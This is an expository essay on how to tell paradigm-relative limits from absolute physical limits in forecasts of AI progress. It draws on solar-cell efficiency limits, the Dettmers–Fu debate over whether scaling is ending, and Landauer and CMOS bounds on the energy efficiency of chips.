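# Paradigm-relative and absolute limits in arguments about AI's remaining headroom

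## What is the difference between a limit of a method and a limit of physics?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on claims about limits. Transistors cannot shrink forever, the stock of human writing is finite, and the design behind today's language models may have a maximum ability that more training cannot raise. These claims concern *headroom*, the distance between present performance and some limit. They are hard to weigh because "limit" can mean two things. An *absolute limit* follows from physics or a mathematical proof and holds for every method within its stated assumptions. A *paradigm* is a family of methods with a shared basic design, and a *paradigm-relative limit* is the best that one paradigm can do, though a different paradigm may exceed it.

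In AI, the paradigm in question is usually the transformer trained on text. A transformer is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) that interprets each word in a passage by weighing it against other words around it. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and then train it further for particular uses. People often draw the history of a paradigm as an *S-curve*, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, and then flattens towards a ceiling. A *successor* is a new paradigm that carries progress past the old ceiling. If one arrives, a second curve begins, and progress in the field as a whole need not flatten.

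The distinction is easier to see in solar cells than in AI, because physicists have calculated the cells' efficiency limits to a decimal place and independent laboratories certify the record efficiencies.

### The ceilings on a solar cell

A solar cell turns light into electricity at a junction, the boundary between two differently treated layers of a semiconductor such as silicon. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon must carry a certain minimum energy, the material's bandgap, to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through unused, and any energy above the bandgap turns into heat. A material with a lower bandgap therefore absorbs more photons but gets less energy from each. In silicon, these two losses amount to about half of the energy in sunlight. The cell also loses some energy by emitting light, as anything that absorbs light must. In 1961, William Shockley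 and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency a cell could reach given these losses. *New Strategies for Solar Cells Beyond the Visible Spectral Range* (2021) gives the modern value of this Shockley–Queisser limit as about 33.7% in ordinary sunlight.

That figure applies to cells with one junction, whereas a tandem cell has two. In one leading type, a layer of perovskite (a family of crystals) absorbs the more energetic light and a silicon cell underneath absorbs much of what passes through. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi passed 33.7% in November 2023 with a tandem cell at 33.9%. In July 2026 it announced a perovskite-silicon tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5%, a record that the European Solar Test Installation certified, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). The best large cell made of silicon alone has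 an efficiency of 28.1%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Shockley and Queisser's limit still holds for every single-junction cell. Tandem cells have a different limit, which pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) puts at up to 43%.

Adding more junctions raises the limit further. *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource* (Raizen, Barr and Helal, 2026) gives benchmarks of 86.8% for an ideal conventional device that splits sunlight among any number of separate channels and 93.3% for any ideal device. The 86.8% figure assumes that lenses or mirrors concentrate the sunlight as much as possible, so it should be compared with the 40.7% limit for a single junction under full concentration, given in *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017), rather than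 with 33.7%.

The 93.3% figure, known as the Landsberg limit, differs in kind from the others, and its formula shows why:

η = 1 − (4/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ) + (1/3)(Tₐ/Tₛ)⁴

Here η is the largest share of the energy in sunlight that can become useful work, Tₛ is the temperature of the sun's surface (6,000 kelvin in this calculation) and Tₐ is the temperature of the surroundings (300 kelvin). Tₐ/Tₛ is therefore 0.05, which gives an η of 93.3%. Sunlight carries entropy (roughly, disorder), which any device has to release as heat. The formula does not depend on the device's junctions, material or bandgap, so a better design cannot raise this limit.

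Even the Landsberg limit holds only within its stated assumptions. *Heat meets light on the nanoscale* (2016) points out that a converter could exceed it if its heat source were on Earth and could reabsorb and recycle the heat that the converter sends back. This doesn't help a solar panel, whose heat source is the sun.

### Four kinds of ceiling

A few ceilings, including the Landsberg limit, follow from physical law or proof alone, given fixed facts such as the temperature of the sun. For computing, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) cites Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. Neither faster hardware nor a quantum computer changes this. The proof rules out only a method that works in every case, and as Markov remarks, programmers answer the question for particular programs whenever they review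 each other's code.

Other limits depend on both a law and an assumption that someone might drop. The 86.8% figure holds for *reciprocal* devices, which emit light back along the paths by which they absorb it and so return some energy towards the sun. A device that sent this light to a second, cooler stage would not be subject to this limit, and Raizen and colleagues give about 90% for an ideal two-stage version. The Landauer limit on the energy needed for computing is similar, since it covers only irreversible logic (operations that discard information) and its value depends on the temperature. In mathematics the assumption may be an unproved conjecture. When Markov wrote, most of the limits theorists placed on fast algorithms had not been proved.

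Markov's best example comes from chipmaking. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves, limits how small a spot a lens can focus. Manufacturers print circuits with 193-nanometre lasers, for which the smallest spot is about 69 nanometres even with the best lenses, so the lasers should have failed at features of 65 nanometres. But manufacturers went on to use them for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations of chips. Engineers altered the mask, the stencil through which the light passes, so that the blurred image came out as the pattern they wanted. Diffraction had not changed, but the expected limit had depended on the mistaken assumption that the mask had to look like the pattern.

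Many of the limits that engineers meet apply to only one paradigm, as the Shockley–Queisser limit applies only to solar cells with one junction. Lee (2026), in *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit*, calculated another for a family of ultrathin semiconductors that engineers can stack without matching their crystal structures. In principle, such a cell could have dozens of junctions. With a free choice of bandgaps, fifty junctions under fully concentrated sunlight would approach an efficiency of 84.5%. With only the bandgaps that Lee conservatively assigns to these materials, efficiency levels off near 63.4%, because extra junctions cannot make up for the light outside that range. A laboratory that worked only with these materials would see a plateau and might well mistake it for the limit of all multijunction cells. Paradigms can be nested,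 so the limit depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. For example, "transformers pretrained on human text", "transformers" and "neural networks" may have three different limits.

The lowest limit on a technology is often what buyers will pay for. Solar cells with three junctions of III–V materials, named for their place in the periodic table, reached 37.9% efficiency in 2013 and 39.5% in 2022 in ordinary sunlight, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, 2022). These cells power satellites, drones and a few other niche products. Their makers acknowledged in pv magazine's *Quantum well superlattices for a new world record cell efficiency of 39.5%* (2022) that the materials and processes were too complex and expensive for most mainstream uses. NREL is working on cheaper manufacturing, which would raise this limit without making the cells more efficient.

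### Headroom needs a unit

The efficiency of LONGi's record cell is at most 7.5 percentage points below the ceiling for its own type and almost 58 below the Landsberg limit. Total solar electricity would keep growing even if efficiency stayed at 35.5%, because people can install more panels.

AI has the same complication, with more quantities to confuse. The usual unit of AI computation is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that writers compare them in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of 100. Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP a chip performs per joule. Total computation is that number multiplied by the joules used, so it can rise a thousandfold without better chips if the owners run a thousand times as many.

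Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* as training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software (including better data). If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with a fifth of the computation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that uses it counts as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate sources of headroom, then adds them together on this scale.

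The scale measures progress against an existing method, which is a weakness in any argument about that method's successors. Suppose each doubling of computation in a new paradigm added as much ability as a thousandfold increase did in the old one. The gain from one doubling would then count as three orders of magnitude measured by the old method and about 0.3 measured by the new one. If the old method could never reach the new level with any amount of computation, the advance would have no finite value on the old scale.

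Capability is a further quantity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models it as Y = F(AC), where C is training computation, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and AC is effective compute. Y is the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, which is the length in minutes of the tasks at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The paper assumes only that F is differentiable (smooth), so F could steepen or flatten at levels of effective compute that nobody has reached. Until somebody finds out its shape there, an estimate of the room left in AC gives no estimate of the room left in Y. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) mentions the extreme case of checkers, where more computation cannot improve the play of someone who has the complete solution. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attempts to measure capability directly by putting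 AI models and the tests they take on one numerical scale, without assuming how ability grows with computation.

### The inference from a ceiling, and its mirror image

Many arguments that AI has little room left share a form. Let X be a paradigm, such as transformers trained on human text.

1. Progress within X is near X's ceiling.
2. No successor to X will arrive in the relevant period.
3. So little headroom remains in that period.

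If both premises are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid. But people usually state only the first, and the gap is easy to miss because the same word refers to both the paradigm and the field. For example, someone who wrote in 2023 that "solar cells" were close to their theoretical maximum efficiency would have been relying on evidence from single-junction silicon cells. The claim was fair for those cells, since losses specific to silicon crystals limit them to about 29.4% and the best large one has since reached 28.1%. But it was wrong for solar cells in general, because another kind had already reached 37.9% in 2013. People can likewise shift from using "AI" to mean the systems that laboratories build now to using it for anything they might build later.

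The two premises also call for different evidence. Researchers can sometimes calculate X's ceiling or measure a curve as it flattens. Predicting whether a successor will arrive by a given date means forecasting research and money, and calculating X's ceiling helps little with that. If the forecast is about what people will use, the second premise can be true even when a successor exists, because people may not be able to afford it. Anyone who predicted in 2013 that mass-market solar panels would stay below 33.7% efficiency for the next ten years was right, even though a more efficient cell already existed. A panel that LONGi launched in June 2026 converts 25.2% of the light that falls on it.

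The opposite mistake starts from the absolute limit:

1. The absolute limit lies far above present performance.
2. No nearer ceiling will stop progress, or slow it much, along the way.
3. So progress will be large, or fast.

Here too the second premise is often left out, though the argument depends almost entirely on it. The step to "fast" is the weaker of the two, because the distance to a limit doesn't determine how quickly progress will be made toward it. Between November 2023 and July 2026, LONGi's tandem solar cell efficiency record rose by only 1.6 percentage points, although the Landsberg limit was more than 57 points higher throughout. Forethought's note avoids this error by allowing that very high limits could permit an extreme pace, but adding that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does.

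Markov collected forecasts of how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would last. Two calculations from fundamental physics gave it another 150 and 600 years, while the industry's consensus, based on technology and economics, gave it 10 to 20. Markov judged the physical bounds too loose to obstruct practical computers, which also made them useless for predicting when practical computers would run into trouble.

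## How do people argue from a ceiling on current AI to little room left?

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued from the limits of computer hardware to a very strong conclusion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Dettmers takes to mean AI that can do everything people can do, physical work included. Dettmers, a researcher who has studied how to store the numbers in AI models in fewer bits, thinks it will never arrive. The essay appeared on 10 December 2025. Its argument has six steps, listed here with the kind of claim each one makes:

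1. Computation is physical, so it takes up space, time and energy. (Physical law)
2. Moving data costs more than calculating with it, and the difference grows as transistors shrink. (Partly physical law, partly the way engineers build chips today)
3. The transformer is "close to physically optimal", so new designs can add little. (Engineering paradigm)
4. In every field, linear progress needs exponential resources. (Economics of research)
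5. GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. (Engineering paradigm and economics)
6. Scaling, which means training models with ever more computation and data, therefore has one or two years left. (Economics)

Only the first two steps draw on physics, and the date in the sixth depends mostly on the others.

### What the physics supports

The first step is easy to accept, but it rules nothing out, since a far more capable machine would be physical too. The second step has more content. A processor keeps data it will soon need in small stores called caches. These all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel farther. Dettmers adds that a manufacturer could easily put ten exaflops of arithmetic (10¹⁹ FLOP per second) on one chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to use it.

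That fairly describes chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic. In a comment under the essay, Dirk Bruere objected that Dettmers had ignored memristors, components that can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. Bruere wrote only that they "promise" to be orders of magnitude more efficient, which doesn't refute Dettmers. But the second step covers all hardware only if every design that combines memory and arithmetic fails, and Dettmers gives no reason to expect that.

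Dettmers also compares computers with animals. A primate's diet limits how many neurons it can feed. Humans raised their limit by cooking, which lets the gut extract more energy from food, but then reached another, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough to sustain two larger brains. Dettmers concludes that human intelligence is at a physical boundary and that digital computation is close to "the same limits". The example works at least as well against that conclusion. The primate's limit was relative to a diet of raw food, and humans got past it by cooking. The newer limit comes from human digestion, which does not constrain a data centre. A data centre can draw more power from the grid for as long as its owners can get it and pay for it.

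The argument depends more on the step about transformers, which has less support. Dettmers reasons that any useful processing of information needs two operations, combining nearby pieces of information and bringing distant pieces together. The transformer does the first with plain layers of artificial neurons and the second with attention, the mechanism that weighs words against one another. Dettmers concludes that little remains to gain because the transformer does both in nearly the simplest way, but allows that research might still improve the second operation, with diminishing returns.

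Shockley and Queisser could judge how close a solar cell was to optimal because they had calculated the optimum. Dettmers gives no such number for the transformer. Simplicity doesn't guarantee efficiency either, since the simplest ways of sorting a long list are among the slowest. Even a transformer that moved its data with perfect efficiency might learn less from each calculation than some other design would, so we can infer little about efficiency at learning from a limit on efficiency at moving data.

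### How costs become a physical limit

Dettmers supports the fourth step with two arguments. First, resources gathered in one place compete for space and time, so each addition helps less. Second, ideas in the same area overlap, and an idea that builds on another can usually only refine it. The main example is particle physics, where experiments cost billions and have mostly ruled theories out. Dettmers also reports a conversation with a theoretical physicist who regards all current work in the field as either incremental refinement or made-up problems.

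This is plausible within a single line of research, where diminishing returns are common. But Dettmers also writes that two completely independent ideas can have ten times the effect of either one. The rule therefore applies within an area of research, and a successor would come from outside it. Dettmers anticipates this objection and replies that each new area soon reaches its own diminishing returns. That may be so, but progress could still continue for a long time if new areas keep opening, so Dettmers needs to establish how often they open.

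Dettmers next argues that, since 2018, manufacturers have improved GPUs mainly by adding features that bring a gain only once. They moved to 16-bit numbers, then added circuits specialised for the multiplications that neural networks use, then faster memory, and later went down to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The argument is plainly right about number formats, because engineers can halve four bits only twice before they reach a single bit, and Dettmers's own research suggests that the best formats are already in use. Dettmers says the remaining gains will come from better design of the racks that hold many GPUs together, and will run out in 2026 or 2027.

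Dettmers accepts that larger training runs produce better models, and that each steady gain takes exponentially more computation. While GPUs were improving exponentially, the two trends cancelled out, and developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. If GPUs have stopped improving, the costs become exponential. This is an economic argument, but Dettmers then writes that the rising cost "sets a clear physical limit on scaling" and that further improvements will become "physically infeasible" within a year or two.

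When costs grow exponentially, developers run out of money long before they run out of any physical resource. A company that cannot afford a training run ten times larger has reached an economic limit, which a cheaper chip, a better algorithm or a richer investor could raise. Dettmers may be right that the money will run out soon, but the essay contains no estimate of how much developers can spend or how much a further step would cost, so it is hard to see where "one or two years" comes from.

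The last step, from "one or two years of scaling" to "never", depends on the premise that no successor will arrive. Dettmers defends this premise by arguing that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could not do much to improve GPUs, transformers or the software that runs them, because all three are already close to optimal. That argument relies on the third and fifth steps again. For robots, Dettmers instead thinks that data from the physical world costs too much to collect and that tasks not already automated in factories, such as folding laundry at home, are not worth automating. These are reasons why people might not develop or buy such robots, and they may no longer hold if prices change.

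One passage in the essay fits badly with the rest. Dettmers writes that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have matched the best models without many resources, and that they "might just create the best model" if they innovate beyond scale. If that is possible, then better software can replace a lot of hardware, and AI can keep improving after GPUs stop improving.

### Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu, who leads the team at the AI company Together AI that writes kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs), published a reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks AI systems are nowhere near their theoretical limits. The evidence is *utilisation*, the share of a chip's maximum FLOP per second that a model uses. It was often only about 20% in recent training runs, such as those for the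 models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and is often below 10% during *inference*, when finished models answer questions. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a forum article, similarly argues that most of the computation forecasters count is theoretical capacity that nobody uses.

These numbers put an upper limit on Fu's headroom. Going from 20% to 100% utilisation would multiply the useful computation in training by five, though no real program reaches 100%. For inference, the theoretical factor is more than ten, but this is weaker evidence against Dettmers than it looks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization*, a chip producing text usually has to wait for its memory, so low utilisation is normal at that stage, and the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a fairer measure. Dettmers described this same problem, in which a GPU's arithmetic circuits stand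 idle because data arrives too slowly, so some of the gap that Fu counts as room is evidence for Dettmers's second step.

Some of the room is real, though. SemiAnalysis tracks how much text each chip produces as engineers improve the software, and has repeatedly found large gains on unchanged hardware. In one case in 2026, the output of an AMD chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose 110-fold in 26 days. Such a gain is possible only because the first version of the software made so little use of the chip, so it isn't evidence of how much room is left in software that engineers have tuned for years. But it does show that judging hardware by its early results can underestimate it by two orders of magnitude.

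Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet had their full effect. Counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) fit this. By 2025, developers had trained 84 notable models on Nvidia's A100-class chips and only 28 on the A100's successor, the H100. So even if Dettmers were right that GPUs had stopped improving, models would keep improving for a while as developers caught up with existing chips.

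All of this room is inside the current paradigm. Better kernels, fuller use of GPUs and larger clusters still mean GPUs running much the same kinds of model, and Fu does not deny that this approach has a ceiling. One of Fu's proposals is to train models with 4-bit numbers, which Dettmers lists among the last of the one-off features. They disagree about how much of its benefit has yet to arrive. The room is also not very large compared with the pace of the field. Training could gain at most a factor of five from perfect utilisation. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate new chips add a factor of five in about 16 months. Fu has a good answer to "one or two years" but a weaker one to "never". Answering "never" requires either a successor to the paradigm or the claim that AGI lies below the present ceiling.

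### The forecasts after one year

Dettmers's claim about GPUs is the easiest to check, and the results are mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the peak performance of AI chips rose exponentially from 2008 to 2025, so GPUs did not stop getting faster in 2018. But the gains were especially large for calculations on numbers stored in fewer bits, as one would expect if manufacturers were relying on one-off features. Dettmers's claim was about cost, and peak performance leaves out price. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much has the same performance per dollar.

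Dettmers gives no prices to support the 2018 date, but Stanford HAI's figures allow a partial test based on electricity costs. Each gigawatt of AI data-centre power supported the equivalent of about 320,000 H100 chips at the end of 2022 and about 580,000 at the end of 2025. Computation per watt across all installed chips therefore rose by about 80% in three years, and at a constant electricity price, the energy cost of a given computation fell by more than 40%. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. However, these figures don't include the purchase price of chips, which is a separate part of the cost.

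The same figures support a different point of Dettmers's, that developers are paying exponentially growing costs. Computing capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year multiplies about 36 times in three years. Better energy efficiency accounts for less than a factor of two of that increase, and nearly all the rest came from running more chips on more power. By the end of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Developers have so far been able to pay these costs.

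The forecast about models has done worse. In the essay, Dettmers recalled having suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, and called the scaling improvements of 2025 unimpressive. But *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* found that AI systems had become "substantially more capable" since January 2025, especially at scientific reasoning and autonomous tasks. Stanford HAI likewise concluded in 2026 that AI's capabilities were not plateauing. Dettmers's one or two years end in December 2026 or December 2027, so the longer version of the forecast still has a year to go. Even then, the progress of 2026 would not completely refute it, because Dettmers predicted an end to *scaling*, and models can also improve through better algorithms. But a reader who took the essay as a forecast of little further progress would have been badly misled about the following year.

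### The brain as a ceiling

Dettmers had made a similar prediction in 2015, based on the complexity of the brain. Posting as tim_dettmers, Dettmers gave a version of this reasoning in a forum comment, arguing that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever be able to design. Dettmers added that silicon packed that tightly would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, because adding just a couple of layers to a memory chip ruins so many chips that the process is barely profitable.

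This argument is about silicon, but its main evidence is that the brain does better than silicon. If the brain really computes so densely on 20 watts, physics allows it, and the absolute limit is at least that high. Jeff Brower, another reader who commented under the 2025 essay, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. Brower puts the brain's power at 40 watts, against megawatts for the best AI, and infers that the brain must be doing something other than multiplying matrices, perhaps using a very large memory that it searches by content. Brower sees the gap as a reason to look for that method and says AGI "will happen".

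Neither Brower nor Dettmers can settle the matter with the size of the gap alone. Brower's argument depends on someone finding the other method, and Dettmers's depends on AI having to match the brain's density to match its abilities. It is not obvious why AI would have to, since a data centre can spread its chips over a large building. The remark about layered memory is also out of date, because manufacturers could afford to solve a production problem that had seemed close to prohibitive. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and Stanford HAI says modern AI hardware holds all the data it processes in it. Dettmers's own list of the features that improved GPUs after 2018 includes high-bandwidth memory.

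### The AI100 report

A more cautious version of the argument comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Constantin (2026) covered its third report, published in November 2026, under a headline that sounds much like Dettmers, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, but the panel's own wording is milder. Its first conclusion, reproduced in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling powered the chief advances of the past five years and "is running into data and compute constraints". The panel adds that these constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute", which means letting a trained model do more computation while it works on an answer.

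So the panel sees a ceiling on scaling and, in the same sentence, names what is taking over. According to Constantin, the panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. It concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, though a reader who saw only the headline would probably have expected fewer surprises.

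Whether longer reasoning counts as a successor depends on where one draws the boundary. It departs from the practice of improving models mainly by training them on more data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers had already adopted it widely by early 2026. But the models that reason at length are mostly transformers, and they run on the same GPUs. Longer reasoning relieves the shortage of data more than the shortage of computation, and if Dettmers is right about chips, long answers will stay expensive. The panel also found that frontier models cost too much to train and run, and that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin quotes it. Those financial limits depend on what investors will fund, and higher revenue would lift them without any change in the technology.

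## How far are today's chips from the physical limits on energy?

Dettmers called the transformer nearly optimal without calculating an optimum, but there is a calculated limit for the energy that computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit (a single 0 or 1). Estimates of how far chips are from their limits still range from about tenfold to more than a million-fold. They differ mostly because people choose to count different things, and very little because of disagreement about the physics.

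### What it costs to erase a bit

Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the laws governing the motion of particles never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must be preserved somewhere outside the bit. It ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, which therefore gain entropy and absorb heat.

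A standard thought experiment gives the amount. Put one gas molecule in a box with a partition across the middle, and let the left half stand for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, take out the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has to be in the left half. A gas of one molecule in a volume V has pressure kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives

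W = kT ln 2

If the piston moves slowly, the gas stays at temperature T and all of this work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin (27°C), the work is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. This is the *Landauer limit*, and it holds for every method of erasing a bit whose two values are equally likely.

Cooling a computer lowers its energy limit, but in a warm room this saves nothing overall, because even an ideal refrigerator needs work to pump the heat back up to room temperature. That work brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, described a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit to flip. It works at −269°C, and the energy used for refrigeration cancels much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

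### Why a working switch needs more

The piston had to move slowly to avoid wasting energy. The other problem is reliability. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) traces the practical limits of ordinary chips to thermal noise, the random jostling of particles by heat. The chance that noise carries a particle over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the switch's state is random.

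A rough calculation shows how much higher the barrier has to be. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. To keep thermal errors to one per second, E must be about 44 kT, or 64 times the Landauer limit, and to keep them to one per year, it must be about 61 kT. The error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so making the chip 30 million times more reliable takes only 40% more energy per switch.

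This agrees with Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, who allow one to two OOMs for reliability. (They print the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is too small to matter here.)

Thermal noise determines how much energy a switch must hold but not how much it must lose, and an ordinary chip loses all of it. To write a 1, the power supply charges a small capacitance C to a voltage V, which stores ½CV² and wastes another ½CV² as heat. When the 1 turns back into a 0, the circuit drains the stored energy to ground.

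### A ceiling for CMOS

CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, is the transistor technology that manufacturers use for nearly all present chips. Ho and colleagues estimated the most FLOP per joule it could ever deliver. Their model has one term for transistors and one for the wires between them:

E = (Q × N_T) + (C × L × N × V²)

E is the energy per FLOP. The paper has no exact value for any of the quantities on the right, so it gives a range for each.

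| Quantity | Low | High | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier studies of reliable switching |
| N_T, transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier; one with control circuits |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Ten times better than today; today's value |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
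| N, wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | One wire per switched transistor |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Lowest practical value; industry forecast |

The low figure for transistors comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at a time. Real chips use far more transistors per operation. An H100 has about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick, assuming every transistor on the chip serves that arithmetic.

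Earlier estimates mostly neglected wires. A wire holds charge, which the chip must supply whenever the signal changes, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a metre of wire stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and spreading the wires out would make signals travel farther. The tenfold improvement at the low end of the range is therefore optimistic.

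With every value at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, the two terms are almost equal, at 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for transistors and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for wires. Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates E. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. This is about half of what the midpoints give, because in most draws one term comes out high and makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

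The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones. That lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits. An H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so a 207-fold improvement is possible. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give the range as 50- to 1,000-fold.

The paper leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off, because a change in transistor design removed it as a major limit. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would soon dominate processors' power use. Eighty billion of the flat transistors then in use would lose about 520 watts to leakage, most of an H100's power budget. Manufacturers later adopted FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin for a channel. By the authors' estimate, 80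 billion FinFETs would lose about a hundredth of a watt.

The model counts FinFETs as CMOS, but its ceiling applies only to digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, use no engineered nanomaterials and dissipate the energy of each switching event. It does not cover memristors, which Bruere raised against Dettmers. The model also ignores the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory chips, which may be the tighter constraint.

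### The newest chips

The H100 is no longer the best chip available. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the company's newest GPU, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. (An advertised figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ depends on skipping zeros, so it is not comparable.) AgentWiki, a much weaker source, lists Rubin's power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting. That range is plausible because, by NVIDIA's own numbers, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of the GPUs, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including everything else on the site.

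At 16 bits, Rubin performs 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the CMOS ceiling is 130 to 170 times higher. At 4 bits, it performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and the ceiling is 240 to 310 times higher. The gap is wider at 4 bits because going from 16 bits to 4 raises Rubin's efficiency only about ninefold, while the ceiling in the model rises sixteenfold.

At 16 bits, Rubin is between 1.2 and 1.6 times as energy-efficient as the H100, a gain made over about four years. Comparing Rubin's 4-bit figure with the H100's 16-bit figure mixes precisions and gives an improvement of more than tenfold. The difference supports Dettmers's point about how much of the recent progress came from shorter numbers. The 16-bit gain is also slower than the longer trend that Ho and colleagues cite, in which GPUs doubled their energy efficiency every 2.7 years. At that older rate, chips would take about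 20 years to use up a potential 150-fold improvement.

Manufacturers are also still improving the transistor itself. In June 2026 IBM presented a process that stacks transistors vertically, with up to 70% better energy efficiency than the chip it announced in 2021, according to the journalist Lee (2026) in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*. IBM expects the process to reach the market within about five years. Even the full 70% would be less than one of the seven or eight doublings that the CMOS ceiling allows.

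### Why some people say tenfold and others a million

Michael Frank, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Alexander Edwards of the University of Texas at Dallas were much more pessimistic than Ho and colleagues, who wrote in the same year. They argued that conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limit, with a twofold improvement left on the industry's roadmap and perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise began to disrupt the transistors.

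Yet their slides also give 52.6 million kT as the energy an H100 uses for a single 8-bit operation. (The power and speed they list for the chip give about 37 million.) Either figure is tens of millions of times the thermal energy, kT, which seems to conflict with the chip being within a factor of ten of its limit.

The tenfold figure describes one switching event in a practical circuit. By 2030, according to the roadmap, the signal in such a circuit will carry about 0.2 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or some 48,000 kT. Much of that energy goes into driving the wiring and neighbouring gates, which bring the total to 30 to 40 times the energy of the transistors alone. Designers cannot reduce this total much further without lowering the energy of single transistors to the level of noise. An 8-bit operation takes the equivalent of roughly a thousand such events, or tens of millions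 of kT.

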